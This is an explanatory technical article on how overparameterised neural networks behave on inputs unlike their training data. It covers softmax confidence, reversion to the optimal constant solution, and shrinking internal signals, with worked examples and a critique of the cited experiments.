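# How overparameterised neural networks behave on inputs unlike their training data, and why their outputs can shrink

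## What does a network's output mean when the input is unlike its training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers fit the parameters to examples that pair an input, such as a photograph, with the correct answer, such as the name of what it shows. They then apply the function to new inputs. It returns an answer for any input in the right format. A network trained to read handwritten digits will return a digit even for a picture of a shirt or a grid of random grey pixels, because digits are the only answers it can give. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, regard low confidence on such inputs as a minimal requirement for any classifier. Low confidence could trigger a check by a second sensor in a car or by a doctor in a hospital.

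Statisticians treat the training examples as random draws from a *training distribution*. This distribution combines P(x), which describes how often each input x occurs, with P(y|x), which describes the correct label y for a given input. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution. The term describes an input's source, so a scan from a new hospital's machine can be OOD even if a radiologist sees nothing unusual in it.

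Much of the theory deals with a restricted case, *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays fixed:

P_new(x) ≠ P_train(x), but P_new(y|x) = P_train(y|x)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the classifier's answer can be marked right or wrong. Random pixels are a harder case because no digit is the right label for them, and the best a digit classifier can do is spread its probability across the digits.

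### From input to probabilities

A network computes its output in stages, or *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers φ, multiplies it by a matrix of *weights* W, adds a list of *biases* b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result:

φ_next = σ(Wφ + b)

In this literature, σ is usually the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: σ(t) = max(0, t). For example, a unit with weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5 computes 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 on the inputs 3 and 1, and outputs 1.5. On the inputs 1 and 1, it computes 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 and outputs 0.

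An input's *representation* at a layer is the list of numbers the layer computes for it. The *feature norm* is the length of that list as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the representation (3, 4) has norm 5. The next layer takes a representation φ and computes σ(Wφ + b), where W is the layer's weight matrix, b is its vector of biases and σ is its activation function. If φ shrinks toward zero, so does Wφ, and the layer's output approaches σ(b), which is the same for every input because the biases do not depend on the input.

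In a classifier, the last layer skips the nonlinearity and returns one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, z₁, z₂ and so on. The *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's *confidence*. Training adjusts weights and biases in small steps to lower a *loss*, which measures how bad the predictions are on the training examples. For classifiers the loss is usually *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class.

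### What the training data leave open

An *overparameterised* network has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, usually in many different ways. Strictly speaking, the training examples determine its outputs only on those examples. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. If some region of inputs never occurs in training but does occur in use, two worlds can have identical training data but opposite labels throughout that region. A learner given only the training data must return the same predictor in both worlds, so the predictor is wrong in that region in at least one of them.

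A model with two weights can show what determines the output when the training data does not. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example. The table shows the weights that gradient descent, the standard method of reducing the loss step by step, reaches under different setups. It also shows what each fitted model returns for the new input (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training input.

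| How training is set up | Final weights | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 0 |
| Weights start at (2, −1) | (2.4, −0.2) | 2 | 5 |
| Each weight is the square of a parameter; both parameters start equal and very small | close to (0, 1) | 2 | close to −1 |

All three models have essentially no training error. In the first two rows, the training example can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2), so their component along (2, −1) never changes. Starting at zero therefore gives an output of 0 for the unfamiliar input, and the other start gives 5. Zhao proves the general version of the first row: for linear least squares, if gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest sum of squared weights of any exact fit. The third row changes only how the weights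 are written. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent then favours the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights as the starting values shrink.

Researchers call this preference for some solutions over others the training method's *implicit bias*, which is unrelated to the bias terms b. Underspecification is the general situation in which a training procedure could return many predictors that do equally well on familiar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) points out that ordinary validation cannot distinguish between these predictors, because it tests them on held-out examples from the training distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines and measures underspecification by how many ways of fitting the data lead to different OOD predictions.

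The output also depends on the network's architecture. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, stress that the formula of the outermost region continues indefinitely. They fitted a network of ten units to the curve x² between −1 and 4, and its error there stayed below about 0.27. Beyond 4, such a network must eventually follow a straight line. If it left x = 4 at the curve's true slope of 8 and did not bend again, it would return 64 at x = 10, where the square is 100. More training examples between −1 and 4 would not force it to curve upward outside that range.

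Where the training data do not settle a network's output for an unfamiliar input, the architecture, the starting weights and the training method determine it. These are much the same from one project to the next, which is why outputs off the training distribution can follow regular patterns rather than being random.

### Small outputs, low confidence and wrong answers

Discussions of unfamiliar inputs often conflate the size of a network's output, its confidence and its correctness. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one class a logit of 8 and the other nine a logit of 0. Since e^8 is about 2,981 and e^0 is 1, the confidence is 2,981/2,990, or about 0.997. Dividing every logit by four reduces the leading logit to 2, whose exponential is about 7.39, so the confidence falls to 7.39/16.39, or about 0.45. If the logits are all 0, each class receives a probability of 1/10 and the confidence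 is 0.10. This is the minimum, because ten probabilities that sum to one cannot all be below a tenth. With K classes the minimum is 1/K, so a two-class classifier whose logits are both 0 still has a confidence of 0.5.

In this example, the ranking of the classes stays the same until the logits reach exactly zero. *AOE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, notes that softmax preserves order. Shrinking all the logits by a common factor therefore lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class or the accuracy, so a network can be right at a confidence of 0.45 or wrong at 0.997.

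Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 100 to all ten logits doesn't change them. If all ten logits are 100, the confidence is 0.10.

A weak internal signal leads to low confidence only if the network's biases alone give an uncertain prediction. The logits are Wφ + b, where φ is here the representation that reaches the last layer, so as φ shrinks they approach the biases b rather than zero. If the classes were equally common in training, the biases may well be roughly equal, and the confidence ends up near 1/K for K classes. But if 99% of the training cases for a medical image classifier were healthy, its biases could by themselves yield a probability of 0.99 for "healthy". The classifier would then give about that probability to "healthy" for a scan that produced almost no internal signal.

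Other kinds of output settle at different values as the signal fades. A *sigmoid* output, which converts a single score z into a probability using 1/(1 + exp(−z)), gives 0.5 at z = 0. A regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a temperature or a price, falls back to roughly its final bias. If that bias is 15 degrees, the model predicts about 15 degrees, which looks like an ordinary forecast.

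Confidence and correctness agree to some degree on familiar data. Hein and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. It classified 68% of test images correctly with a mean confidence of 0.75, so it was moderately overconfident. Training encourages this rough agreement only on the training distribution. The same group's network for CIFAR-10, a related set with ten classes of animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. All of its answers were wrong because none of the ten classes is a house number.

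Researchers have warned about this for years. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a page of such warnings, including a 2016 complaint that people often mistake softmax output for the model's confidence. Zhao's explanation is that softmax scores compare the known classes with one another and need not reflect whether the input belongs to any of them. The highest softmax probability is still usually called "confidence", but the term is best read as a label that doesn't imply the model's prediction is reliable.

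### Overconfident, or falling back to a default?

Published findings on how confident networks are on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs seem to conflict. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe a prevailing belief that networks behave erratically on OOD inputs and are often wrong with high confidence. They contrast this with Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel's 2016 observation that classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. The 2023 paper's experiments suggest that predictions on OOD inputs often drift toward the *optimal constant solution* (OCS), the single best guess for a network that ignores its input. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up without limit.

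Some of the conflict is a matter of wording. A network can be less confident on strange inputs than on familiar ones and still be far too confident. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* that a CIFAR-10 network without special protection had a mean confidence of 98% on its own test images and 87% on uniform random noise. Confidence fell, as Hendrycks and Gimpel would expect, but 87% is still very high for noise, since an even spread over the ten classes would give 10%.

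A network's typical behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can also be very different from its worst-case behaviour. The mean confidence of Hein and colleagues' digit classifier fell from 0.99 on digits to 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on smoothed noise. The researchers then searched near each noise image for a similar image that would make the network more confident. Mean confidence on the images they found was 1.00, although none of them looked like a digit.

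But this doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues also tested a digit classifier whose mean confidence fell from 99% on digits to 11% on one kind of noise, just above the 10% minimum for ten classes. Their CIFAR-100 network was more confident on noise (92%) than on its own photographs (83%), whereas the CIFAR-100 network of Hein and colleagues dropped from 75% to 61% on their version of noise. All three are ordinary image classifiers that end in a softmax, and none had training meant to control its confidence on strange inputs. The difference must come from how the layers change the signal. For some inputs almost none of it reaches the logits, and for others it arrives at full strength or stronger.

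## Do predictions move toward a constant as inputs become less familiar?

If the training labels are y₁, …, y_N and L is the loss, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the constant output f with the lowest average loss on those labels:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that a network's predictions tend to approach f* as its inputs become less likely under the training distribution. They call this "reversion to the OCS". They limit the claim to high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, and assume that the mix of correct labels changes little.

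### The best constant under three losses

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the OCS is the frequency of each class in the training data. Suppose a fraction qₖ of the labels belongs to class k, and the network always gives that class the probability pₖ. Its average loss is

−Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from class j to class k changes this loss by about ε(qⱼ/pⱼ − qₖ/pₖ). At the minimum, no such move can lower the loss, so the ratio q/p must be the same for every class. Since the p's and the q's each sum to one, pₖ = qₖ for every class. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, the best constant prediction is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

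Under squared error, the best constant prediction is the average label. The derivative of the average of (yᵢ − c)² with respect to c is −(2/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − c), which is zero when c equals the mean of the labels. A network trained this way to predict house prices would revert to the average price for unfamiliar houses. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than an obviously extreme prediction, because people are less likely to question a plausible mid-range value.

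The third loss suits networks that predict a bell curve, or Gaussian, by giving its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants, the loss for a label y is

ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

The best constant μ is again the label mean. If V is the variance of the labels (their average squared distance from that mean), the average loss at the best μ is ln σ² + V/σ². Its derivative with respect to σ² is 1/σ² − V/σ⁴, which is zero when σ² = V, so the best constant σ is √V. The appendix by Kang and colleagues mistakenly gives V as the formula for σ. If a network treats the digits 0 to 9 as numbers and all ten are equally common, the labels have a mean of 4.5, a variance of 8.25 and a standard deviation of 2.87.

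Predictions can settle at a constant that is far from the OCS. Rocha and colleagues fitted a network with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, to the curve x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the network's output flattened near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other. The average label is about 3 if the training points are evenly spread. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence both that predictions on unfamiliar inputs become more alike and that they gather near the OCS.

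### How the experiments worked

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on less familiar versions of the same tasks. Most were convolutional networks, which are standard for images and apply the same small filters across the whole picture. For text they used DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

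| Training data | Less familiar test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes with artificial corruptions of varying strength | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches, and renditions in new styles | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome product images of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, but different subclasses | ResNet18 |
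| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, but different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Skin lesion images | Images of patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace portraits, labelled with age | The same kind of portrait, blurred | VGG-style |

The skin and face networks predicted Gaussians. On the other six datasets, the researchers trained one set of networks to classify with cross-entropy and another to predict the reward for each possible answer with squared error. The reward was +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They trained every model five times and plotted the spread between runs.

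To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a separate, simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. For images, they used a linear classifier on features from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. For text, they used another DistilBERT. They gave the classifier equal numbers of training and test inputs and recorded the average probability it assigned to the test inputs being from the test set. This *OOD score* is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

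They then measured how far the predictions were from the OCS. For reward models they used squared distance. For the other models they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prediction p and class frequencies q it is

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

With ten equally common classes, a completely certain prediction is at a distance of ln 10 (about 2.30) from the OCS. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others is at a distance of 1.80. If the leading probability drops to 0.46 and the other nine classes get 0.06 each, the distance is 0.43. The distance is zero when every class has a probability of 0.1.

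Kang and colleagues report a clear trend in which predictions get closer to the OCS as a dataset's OOD score rises. The trend was fairly consistent across losses, types of network, and natural and artificial shifts. They show it in plots, without a correlation coefficient in the accompanying text, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the movement than for its size. Each point in the plots is an average over a whole dataset, so a dataset that has moved toward the OCS overall could still contain a few very confident predictions.

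The paper also illustrates the pattern with single classes. The researchers rotated images of the digit 6 and added noise to photographs of cars, and the networks' average predictions moved toward the OCS. Such an average can mislead on its own. If a classifier assigned each noisy car to a random class with complete certainty, its average prediction would be spread evenly over the classes, even though every individual prediction would be far from even. The comparison across datasets avoids this problem because it measures each prediction's distance from the OCS before averaging. The randomly certain classifier would score 2.30, the furthest possible from the OCS for ten equally common classes.

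### Could the outputs simply be getting smaller?

When a classifier's classes are equally common, the OCS is an even spread over the classes, so moving toward it is almost the same as becoming less confident. The KL divergence of a prediction from an even spread over K classes is ln K minus the prediction's *entropy*, a standard measure of how spread out its probabilities are. If all the logits shrink toward zero, the entropy rises and the distance to the OCS falls. The classification results therefore cannot show whether networks fall back on something they learned about the labels or merely produce weaker outputs.

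The Gaussian models can help separate the two explanations. Kang and colleagues point out that the variance these models predict rises with the shift, whereas smaller outputs alone would make it fall. Suppose a network predicts a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for a clear 6. If all digits are equally common, the OCS has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.87, and the KL divergence between the prediction and the OCS is 1.90. Halving both outputs, to 3 and 0.15, increases the divergence to 2.59. To match the OCS, the network would have to lower its mean to 4.5 and increase its standard deviation almost tenfold.

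This argument depends on how the network represents the standard deviation. The paper defines the outputs as μ and σ, but many programmers have the last layer produce log σ² instead, which keeps σ positive. On familiar inputs with a small σ, that logarithm is negative, so shrinking it toward zero would raise σ toward 1. A rising variance is therefore decisive only if the code follows the paper's definition, or if σ settles near the spread of the labels and that spread is far from 1.

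The reward models allow a check without this complication. With ten equally common classes, the average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming a given class and 0 for declining, and these averages make up the OCS. A perfect prediction for a familiar image is +1 for the right class, −4 for the other nine and 0 for declining, which is a squared distance of 4.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 22.5 from the OCS. If every output shrank to zero, the squared distance would be 10 × 3.5² = 122.5. Shrinking to zero would therefore move an accurate model's predictions away from the OCS, but Kang and colleagues found that their reward models' predictions moved toward it.

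Some part of these networks must therefore store the average label and determine most of the output when the input contributes little. The researchers attribute this to the biases, which account for more of the output as the internal signal shrinks.

### Where the design is weak

The Amazon result is the least convincing of the eight. Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had classified wrongly, to amplify the shift. But classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 on the 80% of reviews it classifies correctly and 0.60 on the rest. Its mean confidence is 0.88. Removing the correct cases lowers the mean to 0.60, even though the reviews still come from the same source. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to the familiar reviews. The problem also weakens the evidence about text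 and transformers, because the Amazon reviews are the only text in the comparison and DistilBERT is the only transformer.

The OOD score has a different weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. It measures how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart, and this can have little to do with how hard the new data are. They describe a test set of examples like those in the training data, except that all of them share one feature. If someone selected only the black cats from a varied collection of cat photographs, a classifier could easily tell the selection from the full collection, and the OOD score would be high. A network trained on the full collection would still perform well on black cats, so we wouldn't expect its predictions to revert to a constant.

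The score also stops rising once the classifier separates the two datasets perfectly, even if the test images become stranger. Sketches and pure noise could both score close to 1, although noise has far less in common with photographs. In addition, the hypothesis is about how likely an input is under the training distribution, which this kind of classifier does not estimate directly. The score is useful for ranking versions of one task, but a score of 0.9 on both faces and reviews need not mean the shifts are equally large.

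The distance to the OCS can also change without any reversion if the mix of labels changes, so Kang and colleagues warn that it is informative only when the datasets have similar mixes. For example, if 90% of a medical classifier's training scans were healthy, a fully confident prediction of "healthy" is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, away from the OCS, while a fully confident prediction of "ill" is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, away. If the classifier is always correct and fully confident, its average distance is 0.33 on scans with the original mix and 0.11 on a new set containing only healthy patients. It would appear to have moved two thirds of the way to the OCS, even though it was still confident and correct on every scan.

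These problems don't affect all eight datasets equally. Blurring a set of portraits doesn't change anyone's age, so the mix of labels stays the same. Artificial corruptions also come in graded strengths, so the order of the shifts is fairly clear even without an OOD score. The corrupted CIFAR-10 images and the blurred faces are therefore cleaner tests than the reviews. The researchers also found exceptions, including deliberately manipulated digits and faces with a different kind of noise. They acknowledged this in the title of an earlier workshop version, *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*.

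The finding is also restricted to high-dimensional inputs, and networks with few inputs can behave differently. Rocha and colleagues accept that the experiments contradict the view that network outputs always diverge away from the training data, but they expect divergence when a network has a single unbounded output, few input dimensions and no normalisation layers (which rescale the internal signal). They trained 15 small networks of this kind, using a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU, to reproduce x² from a single input number. Outside the training range, 14 of them diverged in both directions. The other returned to its output bias on one side, but it had the worst fit among the networks of its width.

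### What later work adds

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison across eight datasets, and few studies have tested large pretrained models directly. Confidence measurements by Hein and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues provide a rough check, with mixed results. Both groups' digit classifiers behaved as the hypothesis predicts, but Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network became more confident on noise. Reversion to the OCS should have made it less confident, because its hundred classes are equally common.

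In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) also found the OCS, but early in training. At that stage, their networks' outputs matched the overall distribution of labels, whatever the input. The researchers proved that deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, must pass through this phase if they have bias terms, even when the biases start at zero. Convolutional networks and human learners showed the same early pattern. These results make it more plausible that a trained network's biases still encode the average answer, but the experiments did not test whether the network returns to that answer on unfamiliar inputs.

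Language models are trained with cross-entropy to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so their OCS is the frequency of each token in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that as a model's predictions become less certain, they tend to move closer to the token frequencies in a body of text. Some of this correlation is expected, because a spread-out prediction is usually closer to any broad distribution than a sharp one is. The paper also identifies individual neurons that push predictions toward or away from the token frequencies, including in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, two fairly small language models. This is evidence that language models have a mechanism for falling back to a default, but it supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the next word is often uncertain even in familiar text.

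Tabular foundation models read labelled rows from a table and then predict the labels of new rows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a single prediction that such a model gives to every row far from its labelled examples. The model uses *attention*, which forms a weighted average of information from those examples. If a new row is so remote that every example gets about the same weight, the average no longer depends on the row. Accuracy on these remote rows then equals the share that belong to the class the model always picks. The paper calls the equal-weights assumption an idealisation and defends it only for models with one layer of attention. The derivation supports convergence to a constant, but it does not establish that the constant is the OCS.

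*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test on a large pretrained model. Three of its five authors also worked on the original study, so it is not an independent replication. Kang and colleagues took Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it further (*fine-tuning*) on question-answering tasks. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning, when given only a few worked examples. The test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, but some were unfamiliar because the model lacked relevant knowledge from its original training.

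One experiment used multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For a second copy, they kept the even spread on familiar questions but chose unfamiliar ones so that half the answers were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second copy's approached 50% B and 50% C.

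The original hypothesis would not have predicted the second result. If 40% of the fine-tuning questions were unfamiliar, the overall frequencies would be 15% for A and D and 35% for B and C, and those frequencies would be the OCS. Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose that the model instead learns the best constant for the unfamiliar examples alone:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ_{i ∈ unfamiliar} L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the training signal for example i, such as its correct answer. During fine-tuning, the model can connect familiar questions with their answers because it already has the relevant knowledge. It has little such knowledge for unfamiliar questions, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on them is to learn a good blind guess. The researchers suggest that networks without pretraining lack this prior knowledge, which would explain why their default output reflects the whole training set.

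A second experiment, with short trivia questions, tested whether it matters which questions get a particular label, or only how many do. When the researchers changed the target answer to "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. They fine-tuned another copy with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but without tying them to unfamiliar questions. That copy said "I don't know" at about the same rate whether or not it was likely to know the answer. Overall label frequencies cannot explain the difference, because they were the same for both copies. Predicting how a fine-tuned language model will answer unfamiliar questions by default requires knowing which fine-tuning examples were unfamiliar to it and how they were labelled.

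## Why do a network's internal signals shrink, and when do they grow instead?

A default stored in a network's biases can determine the output only if the signal from the input is weak. Linear regression shows why that signal might or might not weaken on unfamiliar inputs.

### The smallest weights that fit the data

A linear model without a bias returns a weighted sum of the input numbers, written w·x. When many choices of w fit the training examples exactly, the *minimum-norm interpolator* is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, ‖w‖². Zhao proved that gradient descent reaches this solution when the weights start at zero.

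To find out what this solution looks like, take any w that fits the data and split it into two parts at right angles to each other:

w = w_span + w_rest

Here w_span is a combination of the training inputs x₁, …, x_N, and w_rest is at right angles to all of them. The product of two vectors at right angles is zero, so w_rest contributes nothing to the output on any training input. It does make the weights larger because, by Pythagoras's theorem, ‖w‖² = ‖w_span‖² + ‖w_rest‖². Removing w_rest would shrink the weights without changing the fit, so the minimum-norm solution cannot contain it. The solution must have the form w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, with one number aᵢ per training example, and its output for a new input x is

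w·x = Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ·x)

If x is at right angles to every training input, all the terms are zero and so is the output.

Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label 1. The minimum-norm weights are then (1, 0), and the model returns the first coordinate of its input.

| New input | How it differs from the training input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.87) | Turned by 60 degrees, same length | 0.5 |
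| (0, 1) | Turned by 90 degrees, same length | 0 |
| (3, 0) | Same direction, three times as long | 3 |
| (1.5, 2.6) | Turned by 60 degrees, three times as long | 1.5 |

An input of length r at an angle θ to the training input gives an output of r cos θ. The output shrinks as the input turns away from the training input and grows as the input gets longer. An input three times as long as the training input gives an output above 1 as long as the angle between them is less than about 70 degrees.

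The more dimensions an input has, the more ways it can point away from the training inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If the training inputs spanned only 100 of those dimensions, a vector in a random direction would have on average about 3% of its squared length inside that span. Real photographs overlap more than random vectors do, since even unrelated pictures share edges and smooth patches of colour. An input that is a single number can differ from the training inputs only in size or sign. The small networks that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² took a single number as input, which may help explain why nearly all of them diverged.

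Adding a bias b turns this into a small model of reversion to the optimal constant solution (OCS). Suppose the bias does not count toward the size of the weights. An exact fit satisfies w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example, and averaging these equations gives w·x̄ + b = ȳ, where x̄ is the mean input and ȳ the mean label. Substituting for b, the model's output is

f(x) = ȳ + w·(x − x̄)

By the same argument as before, w is a combination of the differences xᵢ − x̄. If x − x̄ is at right angles to all of them, the model returns exactly ȳ, which is the OCS for squared error. For example, a model trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with labels 3 and 1 returns the average label, 2, for the input (0, 1). But it returns 5 for (3, 0), well outside the range of the labels.

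### From one layer to many

Each layer of a deep network multiplies a representation φ by a weight matrix W. Any matrix has a set of input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, each with its own gain s₁, s₂ and so on. The directions are the matrix's *right singular vectors* and the gains are its *singular values*. They determine the length of the result:

‖Wφ‖² = Σₖ sₖ²(vₖ·φ)²

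A matrix with a gain of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another can turn a representation of length 1 into one of length 2 or 0.1, depending on its direction. A matrix with a few large gains and many small ones is approximately *low-rank*. Kang and colleagues propose that training produces such matrices and that the representations of training inputs mostly lie along their high-gain directions. The representations of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so they lose more of their signal.

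The linear example suggests why training might have this effect. At each step, gradient descent changes W by a sum of terms δᵢφᵢᵀ, where φᵢ is the representation of training example i and δᵢ is the error signal that reaches the layer for that example. These changes do not alter the matrix's response to a direction at right angles to every φᵢ. But deep networks start from random weights rather than from zero, so some random response remains in the directions that training has not touched. *Weight decay*, a common technique that slightly shrinks all weights at every training step, gradually removes this response. But shrinking signals don't seem to require weight decay. Kang and colleagues trained their face network without it, and its representations still became smaller as the faces became blurrier.

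A moderate loss at each layer can compound into a large one. If an unfamiliar input's signal keeps 80% of its strength, relative to a familiar input's, at each of ten layers, it ends up with 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original relative strength. The same multiplication can amplify a signal when the factor at each layer is above 1.

| Signal kept at each layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
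|---|---|---|
| 110% | 161% | 259% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |

This toy calculation treats the network as a simple chain. The ResNets in many of the experiments add the output of each block of layers to the block's input, so a block that barely responds to a representation leaves it almost unchanged. An unfamiliar input's representation can still become shorter relative to familiar ones, because those grow more at each block. If a familiar representation doubles in length while an unfamiliar one grows to only 1.6 times its length, the ratio of the unfamiliar length to the familiar one falls to 80% of its previous value.

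As the signal shrinks, the biases increasingly determine the output. For example, a classifier trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs might have final biases that favour "cat" by 0.85, which alone give "cat" a probability of 0.70. If the signal from a clear picture of a dog favours "dog" by 3, the difference of 2.15 gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. If only 11% of that signal reaches the output, it favours "dog" by just 0.33, which is less than the bias towards "cat", so the classifier now predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.63.

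The earlier layers have biases too. If Wφ vanishes at one layer, the next layer still receives σ(b), so the final output depends only on that layer's biases and on the weights and biases after it. Kang and colleagues call this the "accumulation of model constants". Because of these constants, the representations in later layers can settle at a non-zero vector that is the same for every input, rather than shrinking to zero.

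### What Kang and colleagues measured

Kang and colleagues looked for each part of this explanation inside trained networks. They rotated handwritten digits for a four-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs for a ResNet20. At several layers, they compared the average squared length of Wφ for the altered images with its average for images from the training distribution:

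average of ‖Wφ‖² on altered images / average of ‖Wφ‖² on familiar images

A ratio of 0.25 would mean that the typical signal had about half its usual length. In the later layers, the ratio fell consistently as the researchers increased the rotation or the noise, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. This shrinking must happen inside the network, because rotating a digit hardly changes the total brightness of its pixels, and independent noise usually makes an image longer as a vector.

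The researchers also checked whether the representations pointed in less useful directions. For one layer, they computed the share of a representation's squared length that lay along the top singular vectors of the layer's weights. If the representation were (3, 4) and the only top direction were the first axis, this share would be 9/25, or 36%. Doubling the representation would not change the share, so it depends only on direction. The share fell as the images became less familiar.

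They also set a representation near the end of the network to zero, to test what the networks would output with no signal. The outputs closely matched the OCS for both the classifiers and the reward models. The reward models again provide the stronger evidence, because their OCS is not zero for every output. It is the average reward for each action, about −3.5 for naming each class and 0 for declining to answer, so the later biases and weights must encode these values.

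Kang and colleagues found the same trends on ImageNet, where they tested a ResNet50 on sketches and artistic renditions. The effect is therefore less likely to be a quirk of small networks or artificial noise.

Signals weaken as their overlap with the weights falls, but the measurements don't show that the falling overlap causes the weakening. An experiment could test this by turning an unfamiliar representation toward the top directions, without changing its length, and checking whether the later signal recovers. The test with a zeroed representation covers only the end of the network and a complete loss of signal, so it doesn't show how close a partly weakened signal brings the output to its default.

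*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) applies the same explanation to text. It looks for the part of a text that a classifier uses by comparing the size of the representations that candidate passages produce. This method relies on the assumption that inputs a network has learned to use produce larger representations than inputs it has not. The paper does not independently test every step of the explanation.

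### Does normalisation restore the signal?

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals. Whether this undoes any shrinking depends on the kind of normalisation. During training, *batch normalisation* rescales each unit's signal using the unit's mean and spread over a group of training examples. After training, it uses fixed values for both. If those values are a mean of 0 and a spread of 2, a signal of 2 becomes 1 and a signal of 0.2 becomes 0.1, so the weaker signal is still a tenth the size of the stronger one.

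*Layer normalisation* instead uses the mean and spread of the numbers within each representation. It turns both (2, −2) and (0.2, −0.2) into (1, −1), so, unlike in the toy calculation, a loss of length at one layer cannot simply carry over to the next. The normalised representation can still point in a direction to which the next weight matrix barely responds. And if the network normalises after adding the biases, it enlarges them along with the remaining signal. If the biases make up 90% of the total before normalisation, they still make up 90% afterwards, and the later layers receive a full-sized representation that depends little on the input.

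Kang and colleagues compared networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation on rotated digits and noisy photographs. For the photographs they used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, instead of ResNet20. Within each dataset, only the normalisation differed, and the trends were similar in all three versions. The layer normalisation result is the most informative because it suggests that falling overlap can weaken the signal even when the network keeps resetting the signal's scale. Transformers also use layer normalisation or a close variant, but the comparison did not include a transformer, so it doesn't establish that language models' internal signals behave the same way.

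### Directions that the network ignores

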